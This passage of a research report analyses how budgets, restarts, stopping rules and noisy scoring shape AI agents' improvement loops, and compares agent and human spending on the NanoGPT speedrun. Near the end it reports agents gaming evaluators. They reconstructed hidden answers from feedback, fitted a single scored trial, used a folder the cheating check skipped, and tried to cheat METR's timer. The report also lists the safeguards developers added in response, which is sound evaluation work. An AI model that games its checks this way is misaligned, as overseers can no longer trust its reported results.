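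The results from contest problems and EdgeBench are compatible if the tasks need different amounts of groundwork. A model can write a competitive contest program in one attempt and refine it in a few more. EdgeBench tasks are far larger, so an agent that starts again after two hours may discard its groundwork just as that groundwork becomes useful.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) also found that the shortest useful run depends on the task. The study tested six models on five benchmarks and compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length.

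| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

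Ten short runs helped even with small budgets on questions that a model can answer directly, but on tasks that require many steps with tools, they helped only with budgets of millions of tokens.

This comparison favours the ten runs in two ways. First, they count as a success if any one of them succeeds, which assumes that someone can identify the successful one. Second, many of the long runs stopped well before their limit, so ten runs could spend much more of the budget than one. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On Humanity's Last Exam, when the models received no feedback, 98% of runs ended this way and 2% used up their tokens.

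Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. That result is based on only 12 problems, but it is consistent with EdgeBench, where the still newer Opus 4.8 did much better when it worked continuously.

A budget may have to cover tool calls as well as tokens. In *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) counted the cost of both for agents that search for information. They found that guiding how the agent divided its budget between longer searches and parallel ones gave higher accuracy at a lower total cost.

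### When a restart helps

Computer scientists studied restarts long before language models. A restart helps when a long unsuccessful run is less likely to succeed soon than a new one. *An Improved Generic Bet-and-Run Strategy for Speeding Up Stochastic Local Search* (2018) describes a classic 1993 result by Luby and colleagues for algorithms that always find a correct answer but take a random amount of time. If the distribution of times is known, there is a best time to restart. If it isn't, one can use runs of lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. On average, this takes longer than restarting at the best time by at most a logarithmic factor.

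The theorem concerns the average time to reach an answer. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that cutting a run short improves the chance of success within a limited budget. The theorem also assumes that each restart is an independent new attempt, whereas an agent that restarts may throw away useful work.

A compromise called bet-and-run makes several short runs, then uses the rest of the budget to continue the best one. This could suit tasks where the early choice of design matters most. On the battery-charging task, for example, an early redesign of the charging profile scored far higher than small adjustments to it. A few short runs might reveal such a difference using little of the budget. But bet-and-run would work badly where the best design starts slowly, because it would discard that run after the short runs ended.

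Xu and colleagues tested a related method, FlashEvolve. It starts most new attempts from the best program so far, abandons an attempt after two versions without improvement, and then prompts for a different algorithm. None of these rules brought a detectable gain over simple fresh starts. In nine of 18 runs on one contest problem, every attempt that built on the best program so far started from one that failed all the public cases, and the final score was zero.

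### Longer runs can stall or get worse

The benefit of a longer run also depends on how the agent's final answer is chosen. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) built General AgentBench from 496 existing tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They tested five models with progressively larger limits on accumulated context, and told any agent that tried to finish before reaching the limit to keep working.

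Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off, fluctuated or fell, though in some cases it fell from the beginning. Li and colleagues found that agents often lost correct answers as their context filled up, and they think the accumulated history interfered with the agents' original reasoning. Chance also affected the results, because the agent restarted each task at every limit and could reason differently each time.

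The study took the plateau to begin after the last increase in context that brought a statistically significant gain. For the model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, accuracy rose significantly up to 112,000 tokens but not from 112,000 to 128,000. This method may place the plateau too early, because accuracy can still be rising when the gain isn't significant. When the context limits are close together, each step brings a small gain that is hard to detect with 189 tasks.

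Asking the model to summarise its history before each turn didn't remove the plateau. Feedback from a stronger model, GPT-5, raised accuracy, most clearly on coding tasks, but accuracy still levelled off or fell in later turns.

An improvement loop keeps the best valid candidate, so late mistakes do much less harm than in General AgentBench, where only the agent's final answer counts. When McFadyen and colleagues counted the last answer in a run instead of the best one, success fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then made it worse.

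A good evaluator also makes parallel runs more useful. Li and colleagues found that making four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by about half. But the models often failed to pick the correct attempt, so much of this gain was lost. In an improvement loop, the evaluator picks the attempt, so extra runs help as long as its scores are reliable.

### Spreading iterations across tasks

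Someone with several tasks to improve can also divide a budget among them. The calculations below are original to this report. They assume that both decay laws hold exactly and that the first improvement is worth the same on every task, so its value serves as the unit for measuring gains.

| Tasks | Iterations on each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 500 | 26 |
| 100 | 50 | 219 |

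Running 5,000 iterations on one task yields about 2.8 units, while running 500 on each of ten tasks yields about 26 in total. The extra 4,500 iterations on the single task add less than 0.3 units because most of the gain comes early. Spreading iterations over ten tasks also yields much more than spreading them over ten runs of one task, where only the best run counts, because gains on different tasks add up.

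If some tasks are worth more than others, the best plan is to divide the iterations so that one more would add the same value on any task. If an ordinary task gets 500 iterations, a task whose improvements are twice as valuable should get about 920. Spreading iterations across tasks also helps less if each new task takes a lot of setup, such as building a reliable evaluator.

### A simple stopping rule

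The same laws give a rule for when to stop, because they determine the expected gain from each further iteration. If the first improvement is worth V and each iteration costs c, another iteration is worth buying as long as

V / [t × (ln t + 0.577)] > c.

| Value of first improvement ÷ cost of an iteration | Stop after about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 26 iterations |
| 1,000 | 174 iterations |
| 10,000 | 1,290 iterations |

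Einsia AI's suggested limit of 50 to 100 iterations is right if the first improvement is worth about 220 to 520 times the cost of one iteration. The limit is far too low when an iteration costs much less relative to that improvement, as with a one-second simulation of a valuable product.

During a run, one can estimate the value of the next iteration using the actual number of improvements so far instead of the expected number. After t iterations and k improvements, the next iteration is worth about V/[(t + 1)(k + 1)], where V is the value of the first improvement. If a run has made five improvements in 100 iterations, iteration 101 is worth about 1/606 of the first improvement.

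This formula leaves out the time since the last improvement because, under an exact 1/t law, that time doesn't help predict future improvements. Many people would still stop after a fixed number of iterations without progress, which makes sense if some tasks run out of improvements much sooner than others.

The rule accounts for only the next iteration, which is enough if expected gains keep shrinking, because later iterations are then worth even less. It fails when a breakthrough makes further gains possible. In EdgeBench's gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 took until about the fourth hour to raise its score from 47.1 to 52.3. At that pace, it would have gained a point or two in the next hour, but it gained 7.4. Stopping after four hours would have given up 14.7 of the run's 24.2 points of improvement.

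The rule also fails on tasks that give no credit for partial progress. If a proof scores zero until its last step is correct, the earlier steps show no gain, and a rule based on past gains would stop the agent almost immediately. Deciding when to stop on such tasks requires an estimate of how much work remains.

### How a capped budget can understate what a model can do

Token limits also affect tests of AI capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the test had stopped at 10 million, every model would have failed, including those that could have finished with more tokens.

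AISI analysed cybersecurity tasks together with software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The minimum number of tokens any agent needed for a task rose as a power of the time a skilled person would need, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes a model look capable of only short ones.

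Raising the token cap can greatly increase AISI's estimate of a model's time horizon, which here is the length of the cybersecurity tasks, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so progress over the past year also looked faster with the higher cap, with a trend about 60% steeper.

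Some tests gain much less than others from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores rose with budgets larger than evaluators typically use. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points, and HealthBench scores barely moved even with about 600 times the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

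These results are compatible with diminishing returns, since raising the cap to 50 million tokens multiplied the budget by 20 but the time horizon by only about seven. Only about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite required 10 million tokens or more. A company that pays for each solved task might reasonably stop before that point. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a well-funded attacker could misuse a model has to include those tasks, even if the last few successes are very expensive. AISI is trying to forecast such results from runs with smaller budgets, and lists whether this can be done as an open question.

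## Agents and people compared as spending rises

An agent whose gains are shrinking may still be worth running if people would charge more for the same improvement. In an early comparison in 2024, METR tested agents and human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

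In *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), METR turned the point where the two curves cross into a measure of ability. Let s_A(x) be the improvement an agent achieves after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) the improvement people achieve for the same money. The expenditure horizon, as METR defines it in a later note, is

sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) },

the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people. Counting in dollars makes it possible to add up tokens, wages and the computing time that experiments use. The measure works only if people eventually overtake the agent. An agent that is ahead at every budget has no finite horizon, and if the two curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way.

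### What people spend to make NanoGPT 1% faster

METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants all use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and their models must predict a fixed sample of web text equally well. Contestants can change anything else about the training. Each record-holder publishes their code, and the next contestant builds on it. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half.

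METR used two methods to estimate how much human work this progress took. In interviews, two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to set six records that together brought a 9.8% speedup. That is about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. These estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records with known times, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1% speedup costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

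The true figure could easily be twice as high. The 95% confidence interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone puts the cost between about $1,600 and $3,900. The estimate also leaves out work that contributors did not tie to a particular record. One contributor reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The six records covered in the interviews took an average of 24 hours each, so including this general work would roughly double their cost.

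### Six agent runs from record 78

METR gave six models the code of record 78, from March 2026, whose training run takes 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and experiments. METR started from record 78 because some models in earlier runs from record 12 had remembered later records and copied them. It found no sign that any model knew the records after 78.

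GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again. The other four models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 ended with a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 with about 1%, gains that people usually achieve in one or two records.

METR also recalculated the horizons of the two best models, assuming people charge $1,000 or $10,000 for a 1% speedup. Each crossing point lies on the agent's curve, so the original and recalculated horizons give three points on each model's curve.

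| Agent | Spent | Speedup | Cost of the same speedup from people, at $2,500 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $120 | 0.12% | $300 |
| Opus 4.8 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $3,300 |
| Opus 4.8 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $3,600 |
| GPT-5.5 | $160 | 0.16% | $400 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2,300 | 0.92% | $2,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | $9,400 | 0.94% | $2,350 |

The $14,400 point is above the $10,000 limit, so it probably extends the flat end of Opus 4.8's curve. Both agents cost 40% of what people would charge at the beginning and about four times as much as people by the end. GPT-5.5 gained 0.02 percentage points from the $7,100 it spent after its first $2,300.

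Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of them. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. But cheaper experiments would not have raised the horizons much. If Opus 4.8 levels off at 1.5%, people can match it for $3,750, so its horizon could not exceed that amount even if the agent worked for free. The horizon in this test mostly reflects the level where the agent stopped improving, multiplied by an uncertain estimate of what each percentage point costs when people do the work.

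Some of the gains were also less useful than a human record. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its training data, which brought a gain of 0.4%, and Opus 4.8's shorter training schedule, which brought 0.6% to 0.8%. One of the rejected changes froze part of the network just before it reached the target, which works only for that exact target. Much of the remaining work was adjusting settings, which would help little in training other models.

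Even so, agents had improved a great deal on this contest. Zhao and colleagues had found in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that earlier models struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints.

### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why agents lead at small budgets and fall behind at large ones. In the model, a person and a robot pick apples from the same tree. The robot picks more apples per dollar but can't reach above a certain height. Each apple is a possible improvement, and a low apple is one the agent can find, whether or not people would find it easily.

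Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. Let r_A and r_H be the rates at which the agent and people find the remaining apples they can reach, and x_A and x_H the money spent on each. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

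Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples. For each $1,000 spent, the picking rate is 0.1 for people (r_H) and 0.5 for the agent (r_A), so the agent picks the apples it can reach five times as fast as people do.

| Spent | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 16% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 25% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 35% | 33% |
| $8,000 | 39% | 55% |

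The curves cross at about $4,400, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. Up to that point the agent's speed outweighs its short reach.

The example also shows why running an agent twice does not double the gain. If a second $4,000 run continues where the first stopped, the agent picks less than 5% of the apples, because few low ones remain. If it starts again from the original tree, it mostly picks the same apples as in the first run. Spending another $4,000 on human work gets another 22% of the apples, so an agent that matches a week of human work in one run may not match two weeks in two runs.

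In this model, the amount of work people have already done does not affect an agent's horizon, because people pick high and low apples in equal proportion. Earlier work by other agents does shorten the horizon. Record 78 already included some changes by AI agents, so METR's horizons might have been slightly longer if the starting point had included only human work.

The best plan is to spend on the agent until another dollar would buy more work from people. In the example, that happens at about $2,000, when the agent has done work that would cost about $2,900 if people did it. The agent saves about $900, far less than one might expect from its $4,400 horizon.

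The NanoGPT results fit the model only loosely. In the model, the agent's gains shrink exponentially, which is faster than the 1/t decline in the record model. But METR found that the newer AI models' speedups rose roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars. This slower decline could arise if some of the improvements an agent can find are much harder to find than others. The model also assumes that people can find every improvement, and that no improvement makes another one possible. The second assumption is doubtful for research, where one discovery often leads to the next.

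There is also little evidence that agents find shallower improvements than people do. METR classified the speedrun's first 77 records by how obvious the idea was. Four of them are credited to an AI agent and a human contributor, and all four were rated shallow or moderate. But randomly chosen human records from the same period were rated much the same. One of the four agents found that a setting had had no effect for months, a bug the human contestants had missed.

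### Human gains that did not shrink

Human gains on the speedrun did not steadily shrink. From record 19, in January 2025, to record 82, contributors cut the training time by 57%, an average of 1.3% per record, and METR found that this average stayed steady over time. If the percentage gains had shrunk as 1/k, the gain at record 82 would have been less than a quarter of the gain at record 19. Even with the shallower slope that Erdil and Sevilla found for machine-learning benchmarks, it would have been less than half.

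The estimated hours per record showed no trend either, so a 1% speedup required about as many hours when training took a minute and a half as when it took three minutes. Returns did diminish when measured in seconds, since 1.3% is 2.3 seconds of a three-minute run but only 1.2 seconds of a run half as long.

Returns also diminished earlier in the contest. Before record 19, a 1% speedup cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly adopting techniques that other researchers had already developed. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an idea invented in the speedrun. That idea was Muon, a method for updating the model's weights that companies have since used to train much larger models. A third of the later records introduced inventions. The price of a 1% speedup rose about twelvefold as contributors ran out of existing techniques that were easy to adopt, and then levelled off.

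Borrowed ideas may still have helped to keep the average effort per 1% gain from rising. Contributors continued to draw on new papers and software, and METR did not count the time spent producing them. Basic research plays a similar role in Evenson and Kislev's model. But an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as an imported one, so the growing share of inventions should have raised the average.

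New contributors may also find improvements that others have missed. The two people METR interviewed worked very differently. One looked for oddities in the trained model's weights and rarely read papers, while the other read widely and adapted published methods. By April 2026 the contest had 38 contributors, although ten accounted for 90% of the total speedup. The interviewees also thought their better tools and intuition had made up for ideas becoming scarcer.

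Some of the steadiness may come from what the records leave out. If more people tried and failed as the contest became harder, METR's figures would miss the rise in total effort per record. Very small gains are also hard to distinguish from random variation in training time, so contributors may have combined several small changes before submitting a record. The gain per record would then stay the same even if each change helped less.

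The evidence that the gains stayed the same size is much stronger than the evidence that each took the same effort, because the gains were measured in published timings and the effort was mainly estimated by a language model. For record 46, Opus 4.6 estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40. METR itself doubts that the effort would stay level over a wider range.

The human record also came from a changing group of people over two years, while each agent run used one model for at most five days. A fixed group of people might have levelled off too. A closer comparison would have different models take turns building on one another's records.

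### A two-week programming contest

AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, a two-week programming contest held in 2022, allows a comparison over a longer period with a more stable group of people. Its single problem was to write a program that adds dots to a grid by completing rectangles, with more points for dots far from the centre. The best possible score is unknown, and contestants could submit as often as they liked. Coding agents were not yet widely available, so the results provide a baseline for people working without them.

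In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five separate 24-hour attempts at the same problem. They could see their scores and revise their programs, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Gains in raw score are hard to compare over a run, because a small gain near the end may be harder to achieve than a large one at the beginning. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, avoid this problem because they are based on how often one competitor beats another.

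It also gives a baseline for an agent that learns nothing. Suppose competitor a makes k_a independent attempts and competitor b makes k_b, all from the same distribution of scores. As in the record model, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so a wins with probability

k_a / (k_a + k_b).

The rating system assumes that a competitor with strength θ_a beats one with strength θ_b with probability

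e^(θ_a) / (e^(θ_a) + e^(θ_b)).

The two expressions agree if θ = ln k + c, where c is any constant. With repeated sampling, the rating therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Each doubling of the attempts adds about 120 points on the usual chess scale. An agent gets more from its earlier attempts than repeated sampling would if its rating rises faster than this, and less if it rises more slowly.

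Both agents improved quickly for a few hours, then levelled off within the 24 hours and fell below their repeated-sampling lines. The top 10 and top 50 contestants improved more slowly at first but kept improving for days and finished far ahead. Over the longer period, their ratings rose faster than would be expected from repeated sampling.

This is consistent with the finding that one long run often beats several fresh starts, because building on earlier attempts can help for hours and then stop helping once the agent has exhausted its approach. But the contest probably exaggerates how steadily people improve, because the human groups consist of those who finished at the top, which favours people who improved late. A fair comparison would choose contestants by their scores at the end of the first day and then follow them. It would also run the agents for the full two weeks on more than one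 problem.

### Whether agents are becoming more expensive

The time horizons of AI agents, meaning the lengths of the tasks they can complete, have grown exponentially, but the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of achieving them may be growing exponentially too. If a new model completes tasks ten times as long as its predecessor could but costs forty times as much to run, the cost per hour of equivalent human work has quadrupled, and some of the apparent progress comes from a larger budget.

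The reply to Ord is that long tasks also cost more when people do them, and that agents have not become more expensive relative to human labour. If an agent costs ten times as much on tasks ten times as long, it is no worse a substitute for a person than before.

Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Someone choosing between an agent and an employee needs to know their relative cost. Someone forecasting how long the trend can last also needs to know the total cost, because the money available for the longest tasks is limited. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues finding that any given level of performance gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive.

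The cost of agents relative to people also depends on how close the agent is to the limit of its ability, as it did for Opus 4.8 on NanoGPT. Agents will look cheap in an average over tasks they complete easily and expensive in a measurement taken near that limit.

### Results with newer models

METR's test did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. No one seems to have published an expenditure horizon for these or later models. The closest evidence comes from a separate track of the speedrun, where contestants try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible and may change only the optimiser, schedules, starting weights and some settings.

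Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on this track. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table shows what share of that gap each model's best run closed.

| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
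| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 gained about as much in the following week as it had on the first day. Its returns were diminishing, but it was still improving after 24 hours, whereas the older agents in the programming contest had levelled off by then. Opus 5 also got further than Opus 4.8 in about the same time. Newer models therefore seem to improve faster and for longer, at least on this task.

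These results can't be converted into expenditure horizons, because they count training steps and include no estimate of what people spent. Some models may also have learned published solutions during training, as METR found when it started agents from an old record. However, agents have done well from a more advanced starting point. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 beat the human best of 2,990 steps by 60. That two-week project, which also used GPT-5.5, took about 10,000 experiments and 14,000 hours of chip time.

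Other tests of newer models leave out either people working alone or agents working alone. FrontierML, a benchmark described in *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026), gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to build a machine-learning model. Stronger agents reliably did better with more money, but these budgets are far below the spending at which Opus 4.8 and people did equally well on NanoGPT.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people using different AI assistants to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A better model can thus help people get the same result in less time, even where an agent working alone would level off. The expenditure horizon does not measure that benefit.

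## Noise and faulty scoring late in a run

Improvements late in a run are the hardest to trust because they are small, while the measurement error stays the same size. If two timings of the same program can differ by 1%, a 50% speedup at iteration 1 is real, but a 0.5% speedup at iteration 300 may be luck. The loop makes this worse by keeping whichever candidate scores highest, which favours candidates with lucky measurements.

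Suppose that no candidate is any better than the starting solution, and that every score is the same true value plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The best score will still look like progress:

| Candidates | Average apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 500 | 3.0σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |

The curve would also look realistic. These scores are independent draws from one distribution, so new bests arrive at the record model's 1/t rate. A run of 500 useless candidates would show about six improvements, close to the median of seven in *Frontier-Eng*.

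A lucky high score also makes the loop reject real improvements. If luck accounts for 2.5σ of the current best's score, a candidate that is truly better by σ has only a 7% chance of beating it, and one that is equally good has a 0.6% chance. If one candidate in twenty is truly better by σ and the rest are equal to the current best, nearly two-thirds of the changes the loop accepts will be false improvements.

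Many of the tasks in *Frontier-Eng* avoid this noise by using simulators that return the same score each time, although at least eight of the 47 tasks measure running speed, which varies. When a simulation involves chance, the benchmark averages several runs with fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine the random events. Fixed seeds make a score repeatable, but a candidate can still happen to suit those particular events, and rerunning the test would then repeat the lucky score.

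### METR's rechecks

METR rechecked the six agent runs in its NanoGPT test, where agents tried to shorten a training run of about 85 seconds. The agents could time their programs as often as they liked, but METR told them to try ideas with a few timings and confirm promising ones with eight. Afterwards, METR did at least 40 more runs of every version that had appeared to make progress and of the three best versions from each $500 of spending.

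These checks erased the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and reduced those of the stronger models. The total speedup from Claude Opus 4.8's main changes was about 2% in timings made during the run, but about 1.5% in the checks. For GPT-5.5, the total fell from about 1.6% to 1%. Overlap between the changes may explain some of the difference, but METR attributes the overstatement in the original curves to noise.

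Eight timings per variant were not enough because the agents tried so many variants. Averaging eight timings cuts the noise to about a third of σ, but GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants. Even if all of them had been equally fast, the one with the best average would have looked 1.1σ faster than the rest.

Differences between machines can be larger than the gains. METR describes a human contestant who tried to reproduce a record of 86.10 seconds and got 86.74. With the contestant's improvements, the program took 86.22 seconds, which is slower than the official record but 0.52 seconds faster than the old program on the same machine. The speedrun therefore credits contestants with the difference between two timings on one machine, so the new record became 85.58 seconds.

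A gain can also pass a recheck and still be of little use. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' changes fit to merge. One rejected change by Opus 4.8 stopped training as soon as the model's error reached the target. The error fluctuates during training, so this rule tends to stop when the error is low by chance.

### A rerun that changed the ranking

Noise also affects comparisons between models. In the rerun on *Frontier-Eng*, GPT-5.4's average rank improved from 5.68 to 3.54, moving it from the lower part of the table to first place, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63. GPT-5.4 came first or tied for first on 24 tasks and last on eight.

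This change is too large to come from independent luck on each task. Even if every rank were random, the average over 47 tasks would typically move by only about 0.5 between two runs, but it moved by 2.14. Something probably affected many tasks at once, such as an unreliable connection to the model or a different setting. Adding more tasks would not remove this kind of error, because they would share it too. Only repeating the whole run, preferably at another time, would reveal it.

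The developers reran only GPT-5.4, so the other eight models' results each come from a single run. If another model's first run had the same kind of problem, its place in the table is wrong too. The gap of 0.09 between the top two models is therefore almost no evidence of which is better. A fair comparison would rerun every model, because rerunning only those with disappointing results gives them an extra chance to score well.

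### High scores without better work

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the evaluator. While building *EdgeBench*, the developers checked agents' work for score gains that didn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They found several, and revised or removed the affected tasks before the official runs.

| Task | Agent's best score | Comparison | How the agent got the score |
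|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the dungeon game NetHack | 1,501 | 484, its average over 311 submissions | Luck over many attempts |
| Making a simulated robot walk | 301.5 | about 12, its average over 100 other trials | Fitting the single trial used for scoring |
| Predicting the flow of a fluid | 1.000 | 0.165, the best result from a physical model | Working out the hidden answers from feedback |
| Writing programs by a set method | 0.980 | 0.121, the best result from the intended method | Using a folder that the cheating check skipped |

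The NetHack agent deliberately made its results more variable to raise its chance of one very high score. A program that never improved could produce a best score of about 1,500 in 311 attempts if its scores had a standard deviation of about 350. The gap between 484 and 1,501 could therefore have arisen without any progress.

The fluid-flow agent shows why a long run gives more opportunity to exploit faulty scoring. After each submission, the judge reported the size of the error on every test case. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent used these errors to reconstruct the answers, which might not have been possible with only ten, and then submitted them as a table.

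The developers responded with these safeguards:

- They score tasks that involve chance on several hidden seeds.
- They give less detailed feedback where it could reveal the answers.
- They limit the number of submissions and require a wait between them.
- They check every folder that the agent can write to.
- They cut off internet access where the answers might be online. This had already stopped one agent that searched for the data it was supposed to predict.

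They acknowledge that these measures don't rule out every exploit. METR also had to redesign its NanoGPT task after agents tried to cheat. In the final version, protected code runs the timer, confirms that the model starts untrained, and calculates the error from the model's raw outputs, so an agent can't report a false time or result.

### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

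Even an honest agent with a noiseless evaluator can make its work worse if the evaluator misses part of what matters. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a loop can raise the measured score while lowering the true score at every step.

Their proof uses a program with 2k tasks to solve. Its true score is the number of tasks that it eventually gets right. The evaluator sets a time limit for each task and counts only the right answers that arrive within it. Version i of the program works as follows:

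- On the first i tasks, it gives the right answer immediately.
- On the last i tasks, it gives a wrong answer.
- On all the tasks in between, it waits until the time limit has passed and then gives the right answer.

The measured score is therefore i, and the true score is 2k − i. Each new version makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The evaluator was not counting either of the slow answers, so it registers the gain but not the loss. With six tasks (k = 3), the versions look like this:

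| Version | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After k steps, the measured score has risen by k points and the true score has fallen by k points, half its starting value. The measured gains don't shrink, since each step adds exactly one point.

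The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Moser and colleagues designed the versions to get worse, and an ordinary agent would have no reason to break a working answer each time it sped up another. But a milder form is easy to imagine, because an agent can meet a time limit by skipping checks that matter only in rare cases.

A longer time limit would expose the loss, because version 0 would then score six out of six. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend using a short limit in each round and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of these checks.

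### Where improvements get lost

A loop can also find a real improvement and fail to keep it. *Measure Then Revise* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how much progress loops lose this way. In its main experiments, a language model writes a small program that decides how much reasoning GPT-OSS-120B should do at each turn of a simulated customer-service conversation. Each run produces 12 candidates and scores them on 50 search tasks. The loop then picks the highest-scoring one that uses at most twice as many output tokens as the starting version.

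The researchers also tested every candidate on 65 hidden tasks, including those the loop had rejected. This let them break down the result:

gain of the chosen candidate = ceiling − cap loss − selection loss.

The ceiling is the largest gain on the hidden tasks by any candidate, regardless of how many tokens it uses. Cap loss is the part of that gain lost because the best candidates exceed the token cap. Selection loss is the gap between the best candidate within the cap and the one the loop picked.

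They used this breakdown to compare two ways of dealing with candidates that cost too much. One discards them and asks for replacements. The other, measure-then-revise, tells the model where the tokens went and asks it to make the candidate cheaper. These are averages over six runs of each method with the model GLM-5.3, in percentage points:

| | Discard and replace | Measure then revise |
|---|---|---|
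| Ceiling | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| Cap loss | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Selection loss | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Gain of the chosen candidate | 5.4 | 11.6 |

Sah and colleagues say measure-then-revise does better because it keeps good candidates within the token limit. Only 2 of its 72 candidates exceeded the limit, compared with 38 of 72 for the other method. But in their breakdown, 4.2 points of the 6.2-point advantage come from lower selection loss and only one point from lower cap loss.

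Luck in scoring probably makes the selection loss look larger than it is. The best affordable candidate is the one with the highest score on the hidden tasks, so its score is likely to include some luck. A rough calculation from the study's figures gives each candidate's hidden score a standard error of about 2 points. With that much error, the best of 12 equally good candidates would appear about 3 points better than average.

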